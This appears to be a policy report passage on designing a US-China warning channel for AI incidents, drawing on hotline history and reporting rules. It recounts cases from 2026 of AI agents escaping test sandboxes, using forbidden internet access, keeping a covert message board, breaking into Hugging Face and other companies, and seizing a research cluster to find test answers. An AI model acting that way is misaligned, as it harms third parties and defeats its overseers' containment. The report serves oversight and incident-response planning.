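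Chinese staff answered the hotline when little was at stake. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalled that they picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call concerned anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen", according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, nobody answered the phone, and the two militaries did not speak until about a day later.

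The link also failed in two more recent crises. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top American general, Mark Milley, could reach a Chinese counterpart. In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, Austin asked for a call. The Chinese defence ministry refused, saying the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

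The reported success came in the autumn of 2020, when Milley used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a U.S. attack before the presidential election. Ruhl quotes Milley's alleged promise: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Freeman and McFarland credit Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, with first bringing the Chinese fear to the Pentagon's attention.

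The silences may have several causes at once. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" because the lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Junior officials have little authority to speak, and talking to a foreign government could expose them to charges of foreign influence. As a result, nobody answers until the top leadership has settled on a position.

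These explanations don't all apply equally to AI. The complaint about speeders concerns American patrols near the Chinese coast, so it would carry less weight if an American model escaped. Junior officials' lack of authority would matter just as much. The contrast between 2020 and 2023 also suggests that Beijing is more willing to talk when it needs information than when Washington wants an explanation. If so, Chinese officials would be more likely to answer a call after an unexplained intrusion into their own power grid than after the escape of a Chinese model. Freeman and McFarland take one remedy from Ruhl, a text line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without formally replying, so that the sender at least knows somebody has read it.

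### Regular talks and routine notices with China

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, set up regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea and in the air. China suspended the talks in 2022. They resumed in Hawaii in April 2024, the first meeting since late 2021, according to AFP's *US, China resume talks on safe military interactions* (2024). The 2026 annual session was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and overlapped with the Shenzhen summit. The officers reviewed the past year under the two countries' rules for air and sea encounters and exchanged ideas for the 2027 working group, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

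Godek and Elmgren, who modelled their AI dialogue on the agreement, attribute its survival to regular meetings, a narrow subject and some practical or strategic value for both sides. That is a fair explanation of how it has lasted 28 years, but the gap after 2021 would have hurt an AI dialogue much more than a maritime one. Ships and aircraft change slowly, but a list of dangerous model capabilities drawn up in late 2021 would have been badly out of date by April 2024.

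Beijing has often been willing to negotiate new channels once a crisis is over. The talks that produced the leaders' hotline followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the two militaries formed a working group on crisis communication in 2020, a tense year. That group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Freeman and McFarland warn against reading such talks as a sign that Beijing wants fast contact during a crisis. The same warning applies to the AI channel the two governments promised in September 2026.

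China has a better record with routine notices about its own planned actions. In 2009 it agreed with Russia that each would notify the other before launching a ballistic missile with a range over 2,000 kilometres in the other's direction, and they extended the agreement in 2020. China has no such agreement with the United States, but in September 2024 it gave Washington 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test into the Pacific. Maloney treats this as a foundation for a formal agreement. Officials can approve a notice of this kind well in advance, and sending it admits no fault, but neither would be true of a message about an escaped model.

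### Duties to report nuclear accidents and epidemics

Two international agreements go further than any of these lines because they oblige governments to report their own accidents or outbreaks. The first was a response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats had asked questions. Five months later, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

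The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and it lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The government where the accident happened also first judges whether the release is serious enough to report. An AI agreement would need a similar test of cross-border harm, but an escaped model would not emit radiation that other countries could detect, as Sweden did after the Chernobyl accident.

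The International Health Regulations, as adopted by member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2005, set deadlines. A government should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. It asks four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread across borders, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO may also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

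The early days of Covid-19 tested these rules. Doctors in Wuhan saw patients with an unexplained pneumonia during December 2019. WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the website of the city's health commission. It asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received details on 3 January. The virus's genetic sequence became public around 11 January, about a week after Chinese laboratories first decoded it. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when the virus had already reached more than a dozen other countries.

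Member states responded by amending the regulations in 2024, but added no penalties for late reporting, and the United States rejected the amendments in 2025. The case suggests that a duty to report is most useful when paired with a right to ask questions. WHO could ask questions on the basis of a public notice, without waiting for a formal notification. The case also exposes a weakness in the 24-hour rule. The 24 hours start when the government finishes its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. An AI agreement that copied the rule would have the same flaw unless the 24 hours started when a company first detected the problem.

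### What the lasting arrangements had in common

Elmgren and Koh recommend routine use, a narrow scope and civilian hosts for an AI channel. The bilateral cases give some support to each recommendation.

| Arrangement | Routine contact | Scope | Hosts | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Daily | Notifications under agreements | U.S. State Department; Soviet, later Russian, defence ministry | Still working in 2023, during the war in Ukraine |
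| Colorado centre (1999–2000) | Continuous for a few weeks | Missile launches of 500 km or more | Militaries | Went ahead despite Serbia and Chechnya |
| Moscow centre (2000) | None | Missile and space launches | Defence ministries | Never opened |
| U.S.-China leaders' hotline (1998) | Little known | Any urgent matter | Leaders' offices | No timely contact in 1999 or 2001 |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Test and courtesy calls | Military matters and crises | Defence ministries | Worked in 2020; failed in 2022 and 2023 |
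| Maritime agreement (1998) | Regular meetings | Safety at sea and in the air | Militaries | Suspended in 2022, resumed in 2024 |

The evidence best supports routine contact, although the defence link also had some, and its courtesy calls did not prepare anyone to take a difficult call. Older evidence also supports routine contact. American and Chinese officials began regular talks in the 1950s, even though their governments did not recognise each other, and continued them until 1971. Freeman and McFarland note that the talks may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but credit them with lowering the risk of war on several occasions.

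The evidence that a narrow remit helps is mixed, because the Moscow centre had one and still failed. The evidence for civilian hosts is even weaker. Only the American half of the 1987 pair sits in a civilian ministry, and the Russian half has worked well enough inside a military one. The better argument for civilian hosts is that China cancelled several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit, and could easily have cancelled an AI channel housed in a defence ministry too.

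Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of other differences between the cases. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had treaties that required messages, and they linked two countries with roughly equal nuclear forces and decades of practice at arms control. Any of these could explain why they lasted. The pattern in the table could also reflect the partner more than the design, since Moscow usually answered and Beijing usually did not. Causation may also run the other way, because governments on tolerable terms will exchange more routine messages. Ruhl adds that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the hotline. The public record may therefore omit successes that both sides preferred to keep quiet.

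### Missile launches and AI incidents

The most successful of these arrangements dealt with missiles, which are unusually easy to watch. Satellites can detect a long-range missile's bright plume, and radar can then track the missile. Launches are rare enough for officers to examine each one. Under the 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow announce the date, launch area and impact area of a long-range missile test at least 24 hours ahead. The receiving side can check the notice against its own sensors, so it would soon discover a false one.

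An escaping model produces no such signal. Its files cross the internet amid other traffic, and its break-ins may look like the work of ordinary criminals. AI incidents are also far more common than missile launches. Ruhl pointed in 2024 to thousands of entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, but most of them would not concern a warning centre. A government cannot announce an escape a day ahead, because nobody schedules one. It always knows about its own missile tests, but it may learn of a company's escaped model only after the other country does.

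Even missile sensors have raised false alarms. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. Petrov knew what a launch should look like, but analysts at an AI centre would have much weaker signs to work from. They would probably miss real escapes as well as raise false alarms.

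## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning?

The September 2026 agreement promises a channel for AI incidents but does not define "AI incident". The definitions that negotiators could borrow would have triggered almost no warnings during the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a string of break-ins by their own models. Most of those cases were small, so sending no warning would often have been right. The hard case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were uncontained for more than a week before the company noticed.

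If the threshold is too low, the line will carry so many trivial messages that the people reading them will stop paying attention. Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when its automated checks flagged faulty training environments (the practice tasks on which models learn) faster than staff could deal with them. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the flags, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Officials in Washington and Beijing would have a further reason to tire of false alarms, because every message would come from a rival and someone would have to work out why it was sent.

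If the threshold is too high, the warning will come after the damage. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls incident channels inherently retroactive, which is fair if only completed harm counts. But a team at OpenAI saw agents using forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a lower threshold could in principle have produced an earlier warning.

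### The incidents disclosed from July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", meaning software that carries out a long task by itself.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models left the test environment and searched for the test answers.

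The full chronology followed on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server, which becomes their message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices such activity around this time |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out the server; the managers who respond do not know about the message board |
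| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server; the agents restore their message board and their internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread across several of its computing clusters |
| 13–19 July | Agents work their way into OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
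| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and many credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and delayed its most advanced training runs. The Center for American Progress says state attorneys general have opened investigations into the company. The break-in did not improve the models' scores, and many of them had already found the right answers days earlier.

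OpenAI's other disclosures that summer were smaller. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on 20 July the company described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 28 July OpenAI added that models had got into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face breach, and into a few more during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another internal model, from the same family as the then unreleased Astra, that created administrator credentials for itself.

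In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

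In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company's systems and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

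The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July and told the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

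The Chinese case is the mildest. It involves Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Frontier Security, an American start-up that tested the model, reported that it reached the public internet from a test environment that Frontier had expected to contain it. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' sites, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and it found the answers on public pages. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) covers a dispute over the cause. Frontier blamed both missing guardrails in the model and a gap in the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, which publishes the testing software, rejected Frontier's criticism of the software and pointed out that users have to configure it themselves.

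Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out of the test environment, and OpenAI mentions no such copying in its two accounts. The companies could therefore end each incident by stopping their own test runs. That would not work if a model kept running on someone else's machines, which is the scenario that most worries advocates of a warning centre.

### Testing the definitions

Elmgren and Koh require a discrete, dangerous event that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Besides loss of control, their examples include criminals stealing model weights and a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. The Hugging Face case shows how hard this wording would be to apply during an incident.

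The break-in of 11 July was a discrete event, but the behaviour behind it had been building up for two months. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run. This gradual increase resembles the slow-moving problems that Elmgren and Koh exclude, although it was among the earliest signs of trouble.

The condition about a large-scale response is even harder to apply, because officials cannot tell how large a response an incident needs until they know how far it has spread. In hindsight, the security teams of two companies and their advisers were enough, so this incident probably does not meet the condition. But on 12 July, when unidentified agents were moving through several clusters, a cautious official might have decided that it did.

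Elmgren and Koh would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. But OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was facing a state attack before anyone could tell it whose agents they were.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replace the single line with degrees. They rate loss of control by severity, which depends on how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales from 0 to 100, using economic damage as a stand-in. On the severity scale, $1.4 billion of damage scores 62 and $555 trillion scores 100, so every ten points represent roughly thirty times as much damage. They distinguish three degrees:

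- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the level of damage at which American agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

All the summer's break-ins were deviations. Reporting every deviation would soon overload the channel, but waiting for bounded loss of control might delay a warning until the damage had passed a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues designed the degrees to help governments prepare, and they warn that the boundaries are not exact. For a duty officer, persistence is a more useful measure than damage. Nobody can add up the damage in the first hour, but the operator may be able to say whether the system is still running and whether anyone can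 stop it.

Beijing's test is different. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two principles for discussing AI with the United States. CCTV called for the two sides to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and for Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress reports that observers widely read the post as a statement of Chinese conditions. It accepts the distinction as a starting point and recommends a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later.

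The distinction would usefully keep disputes over chip exports and the copying of American models off the line. However, it sorts complaints by motive rather than by harm, so a government could dismiss an unwelcome message as competition. For example, when an American company announced that Kimi K3, a Chinese rival's model, lacked safeguards, the White House was accusing Chinese developers of copying American models. Beijing could call the announcement competition even if every technical detail were correct.

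### Two vocabularies for "loss of control"

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is used broadly in everyday language. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) used it in the headline *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), which begins "Kimi K3 has lost control too", though the article says the model only looked up answers and attacked nobody. Official usage is also broad. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, a phrase that could refer to the direction of a whole technology as easily as to one escaped model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether it could exceed human control, according to Thorbecke.

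American experts more often use "loss of control" to mean that a particular system has escaped its operators, and many add that the operators may never regain control. But American usage also varies. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, counts any of seven kinds of behaviour as loss of control, including operating "beyond the scope intended" by the people in charge. The Kimi K3 case would probably qualify under the bill, as it did in the Chinese headline. The two countries therefore differ less than the disagreement among their own writers might suggest, and a better translation would not settle what the term covers.

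GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* similarly finds that the vocabulary differs but the worry is much the same. It also finds some agreement on which models deserve special attention. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point of around 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could use such a figure to decide which models to watch, but not which events to report.

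The closest thing to common wording comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where Chinese and Western scientists described AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". Both governments could probably accept that wording, but it sets the threshold for a warning far too high. They may find it easier to agree on examples than on a definition. The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face case and let the Chinese ask questions. Officials could then sort the summer's other cases together and see where they disagree.

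### Three tiers, applied to the summer's cases

Elmgren and Koh propose a framework of three tiers to govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case, but their preview does not describe the tiers. It does say that they draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a government about a qualifying incident, and treat incident response as a third activity. A scheme for the two governments could follow the same lines:

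- A routine report, at the next scheduled exchange, for an incident that is over and did little harm.
- A notification within a day, when a system has broken into outside machines and either the harm may reach the other country or nobody can yet show that the system has stopped.
- An emergency call at once, when a system is still active, its operator cannot stop it and serious harm to the other country is likely.

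This scheme is only an illustration, but it makes the definitions easier to compare.

| Incident | IAPS definition | Apollo degree | Beijing's "genuine security threat" | Tier and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Arguable on 12 July; probably not in hindsight | Deviation | Probably | Notification, 20 July |
| OpenAI model posting to GitHub | No | Deviation | Doubtful | Routine report, after 20 July |
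| Anthropic's three break-ins | No | Deviation | Arguable | Notification for the malicious package, 24 July; routine report for the others |
| Mythos 5 in British tests | No | Deviation | Doubtful | Routine report, after 4 August |
| Kimi K3 | No | Deviation at most | Beijing would probably say no | Routine report, August |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Danger to life, but doubtful on scale | None, since people stayed in control | Yes | None in time |

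None of the cases would have justified an emergency call based on what the companies knew when they discovered them. A better definition would not have led OpenAI to send a notification much before 20 July, because the company did not know that its models were inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion sooner and published its own notice on 16 July. If the rules let either side report a suspected incident of unknown origin, a notification could have gone out by then.

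The malicious package did less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but the case for a notification is still strong. Anyone in the world could have installed the package while it was public, and Anthropic's account does not give the locations of the 15 affected systems. The case is even stronger for the break-in at Australian government servers, which became public in September, because the victim was a foreign state. But a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reached the Australian government.

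Because anyone can run an open-weight model, the duty to send a warning would have to fall on the government of the country where the system is running, or on whichever government finds out first. If each country instead had to report incidents involving models developed there, China would have had to report the Kimi K3 incident, even though an American company was running the test and Moonshot had no control over it.

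### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

American forces nearly boarded the ship in the last row before a late review exposed the error in an AI-assisted intelligence report. This was a different class of accident. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, placing it in the middle of the war with Iran. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted.

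According to Feng, the analyst worked at U.S. Special Operations Command, gave the chatbot secret intelligence about the ship's manifest and then used AI again to write the report. CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. In retelling the story, Feng blames the chatbot for the mistake, while The Straits Times blames the analyst.

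This incident came closer to causing a war than any other AI incident between the two countries that year. The chatbot answered a question, and people believed the answer and acted on it. Nobody lost control of anything, so Apollo's degrees do not apply. Elmgren and Koh's definition comes closer because a malfunction endangered life, but cancelling one operation is hardly a large-scale response.

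A notification would not have helped much. The Americans did not know they had made a mistake until the review, and by then the danger had passed. Telling Beijing then would have meant admitting to a planned boarding and revealing that American intelligence had information about the ship's manifest. If the boarding had gone ahead, the two militaries would have needed to talk at once, and the Defense Telephone Link or the crisis memorandum they promised in September would suit that better than a civilian AI channel.

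Such episodes may still be worth discussing afterwards. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that cooperation could focus on keeping technical failures from becoming security crises, without either side sharing military models or sensitive data. The regular dialogue could cover errors by AI advisers, while the incident channel remained limited to systems acting without permission.

### What a first message should contain

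A duty officer who receives a notification needs to know which system is involved, when the incident began, whether it is over, what it has affected and whether the sender wants help. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard template from existing schemes, including the OECD's reporting framework. Such schemes mainly classify harm after the event, so a template for live incidents would need to emphasize containment more.

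OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face show how much a company can say at first and how much it has to add or correct later.

| Field | 21 July | Added or corrected later |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | 28 July: the second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Time | No starting date | 26 August: full chronology from 12 May |
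| Containment | Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems | 28 July: OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype |
| Effects | Theft of test answers from Hugging Face's database | 28 July: accounts on four other services; 26 August: control of an OpenAI research cluster |
| Help wanted | None | None |

The statement of 21 July would have made a serviceable first message. It identified the source and made clear that the intrusion was an accident during a test, which is what a foreign government would most want to know. But it gave no starting date, so a Chinese network operator would not have known how far back to search its records. It also described one of the models misleadingly. Waiting for certainty would have delayed the message until late August, so a template should let the sender mark each item as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and should set a time for the next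 update.

A warning can be issued before the cause of an incident is known. On 30 July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later it described them as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning that suited the model's task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. The company that built the models needed a month to reach that view, so a threshold that depended on misalignment could not be applied on the first day.

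The sender should also leave out the technical details of how the system got in, at least until the owners of the affected software have fixed it. Those details would help the receiving government defend its own networks but also show it how to attack others. A short list of the affected products and the signs of intrusion would give defenders most of what they need.

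## How would the centre find out that something was wrong?

A warning centre could learn about an escaped AI model from the model's developer, from the company whose computers it runs on, from a victim, or from traces on the public internet. The developer and the hosting company hold the best evidence, but no American or Chinese law requires them to share it with the other country's government. Anyone may collect public traces, but *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) concluded that these cannot by themselves reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

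The two governments could build a centre that only relays their messages. Staff would check each message, translate it and pass it on. Such a centre would need no access to companies and would raise few legal problems, but its staff could never know more than the governments did.

A centre that gathered its own signals might notice an incident before either government did, but it would rely on data that companies and governments could withhold at any time. A cheaper compromise would be a relay centre with a small team that reads public sources and has the right to question companies, much as the World Health Organization may ask governments about rumoured outbreaks.

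### What developers can see

A developer can record what its model was asked to do, which tools it called, which machines it contacted and how much computing power it used. Automated monitors can flag a suspicious step within seconds, but people may take much longer to notice or act, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Companies can lawfully share much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, and they could have sent the same facts to a joint centre. Raw logs are harder to share because they may contain customers' conversations, trade secrets and unpatched software flaws. American export controls cover some technical information as well as goods, so lawyers would want to check what technical information about the model a log contained. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or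 law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A warning centre is neither, but a Chinese company would probably want the same approval before sending logs to an office with American staff. The centre should therefore expect short statements of fact from developers.

### What companies must report

Several governments already require developers or network operators to report serious incidents. The deadlines range from an hour to 15 days, generally counted from when the company discovers the problem.

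| Place | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | 72 hours |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
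| China | National rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators |

The American deadlines come from state laws, and Congress has not passed a national equivalent. In California, developers normally report to the state's emergency office, and to law enforcement when the threat is imminent, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The list does not include whether the system is still running.

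California's threshold is also high. Under the 2025 text, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report it. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

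CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even the legislators and the governor may receive copies with trade secrets blacked out. The law lets the state pass reports to the federal government but names no foreign recipient. A report of an incident in San Francisco would therefore have to go from the company to the state capital and then to Washington before the State Department could tell Beijing. As it puts the law into practice, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort urgent reports from the rest, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

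California also collects some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are too infrequent to serve as an alarm, but officials could use them to decide which companies to call first.

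The EU's Code is voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies may use the Code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and that those who don't sign must show this in another way. The Code treats a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, so the five-day limit would apply to such an escape. The Code also provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a clause the United States and China could copy without giving anything up.

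China's deadlines of one and four hours are the shortest in the table, but they apply to serious cybersecurity incidents in general. If a runaway model broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have to report the intrusion whether or not it suspected an AI system. A developer whose model behaved strangely in a test might not have to report it. China's guidelines for generative AI, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The reports go to Chinese authorities, who would decide what an American official could see.

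### A three-phase national regime

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stronger American law, modelled on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It would work in three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim then counts as an incident.
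2. The developer notifies a government agency at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and its documentation. It can then order all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

This definition includes near misses, unlike a threshold based on deaths or damage, and officials don't have to guess every kind of incident in advance. But the fewer claims a developer makes, the fewer events it has to report, so the agency would need to set a minimum list of claims. The proposal also covers only models already available to the public, whereas much of the trouble in the summer of 2026 arose in companies' internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

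The law would help a joint centre mainly by giving Washington the facts within a day and the power to check them. A similar law in China would make even a simple relay between the two governments far more useful.

### Cloud companies and cybersecurity agencies

A model that copies itself to rented servers leaves records with the company that owns the servers. Cloud and data-centre operators know which account rented which machines, who paid and where the network traffic went, and they can see a sudden jump in use almost immediately. But they usually cannot tell whether the customer is a person, an ordinary program or an escaped model. Bollinger and colleagues think these companies are unlikely to share such records voluntarily, and expect wider access to come only through regulation.

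American law generally bars cloud providers from disclosing the content of customers' communications, with exceptions such as legal orders and some emergencies. China's restrictions on sending data abroad also apply to cloud companies. A provider could more easily share the internet address behind an attack, or confirm that it had shut down a particular account. Even this would help the Chinese engineers in the opening example, who need to know whether the machines attacking their power grid are still running.

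Victims report intrusions to national cybersecurity agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States and the emergency response team CNCERT in China. The agencies' public warnings raise no legal problem. On 17 November 2026 the American agency urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw that a start-up had found, with the help of AI, in the widely used programming language Java. Chinese and American defenders could read the notice at the same time. But such notices usually appear only once a fix is ready. The agencies also hold secret information about intrusions, some of it about each other's intelligence services, and neither government would give this information to a joint staff.

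### What outsiders can see

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available information, such as company filings, social media posts and internet records. Bollinger and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Impact, spent twelve weeks studying whether this kind of analysis could detect loss of control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, including cybersecurity specialists and people who investigate weapons programmes and human rights abuses from public sources.

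The paper considers two situations. In one, an AI agent escapes from its developer and acquires money and computing power. In the other, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its systems, and the agent gradually does more than anyone intended. The paper ranks the second as more urgent because today's systems are already capable of this. But a joint centre would have more use for methods that detect escaped agents, since an agent that stays inside one ministry or bank is mostly that institution's problem.

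The study lists 12 kinds of trace and gives priority to three methods:

- Analysts can collect conversations with chatbots that users post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 of these and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period.
- They can search records of internet domains, security certificates and hosting for signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself. The study puts most weight on traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of them at every step of its reasoning.
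- They can compare what a system tells its operators with what it has done, to catch plausible explanations that hide the extent of its activity.

The first method already works on a large scale, but it mostly finds chatbots misbehaving in conversation, which is very different from a model operating outside human control. The increase may also be partly due to more people using AI and posting the results. A table in the study rates the second method, detecting copying, as "low" in feasibility without regulatory access, and the study notes that most of the relevant network data is not public. Its summary nevertheless presents all three methods as possible without help from developers or intelligence agencies. The method that would matter most to a warning centre is therefore the least open to outsiders. It would also miss an open-weight model running on private hardware, because that model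 would not have to contact a cloud company.

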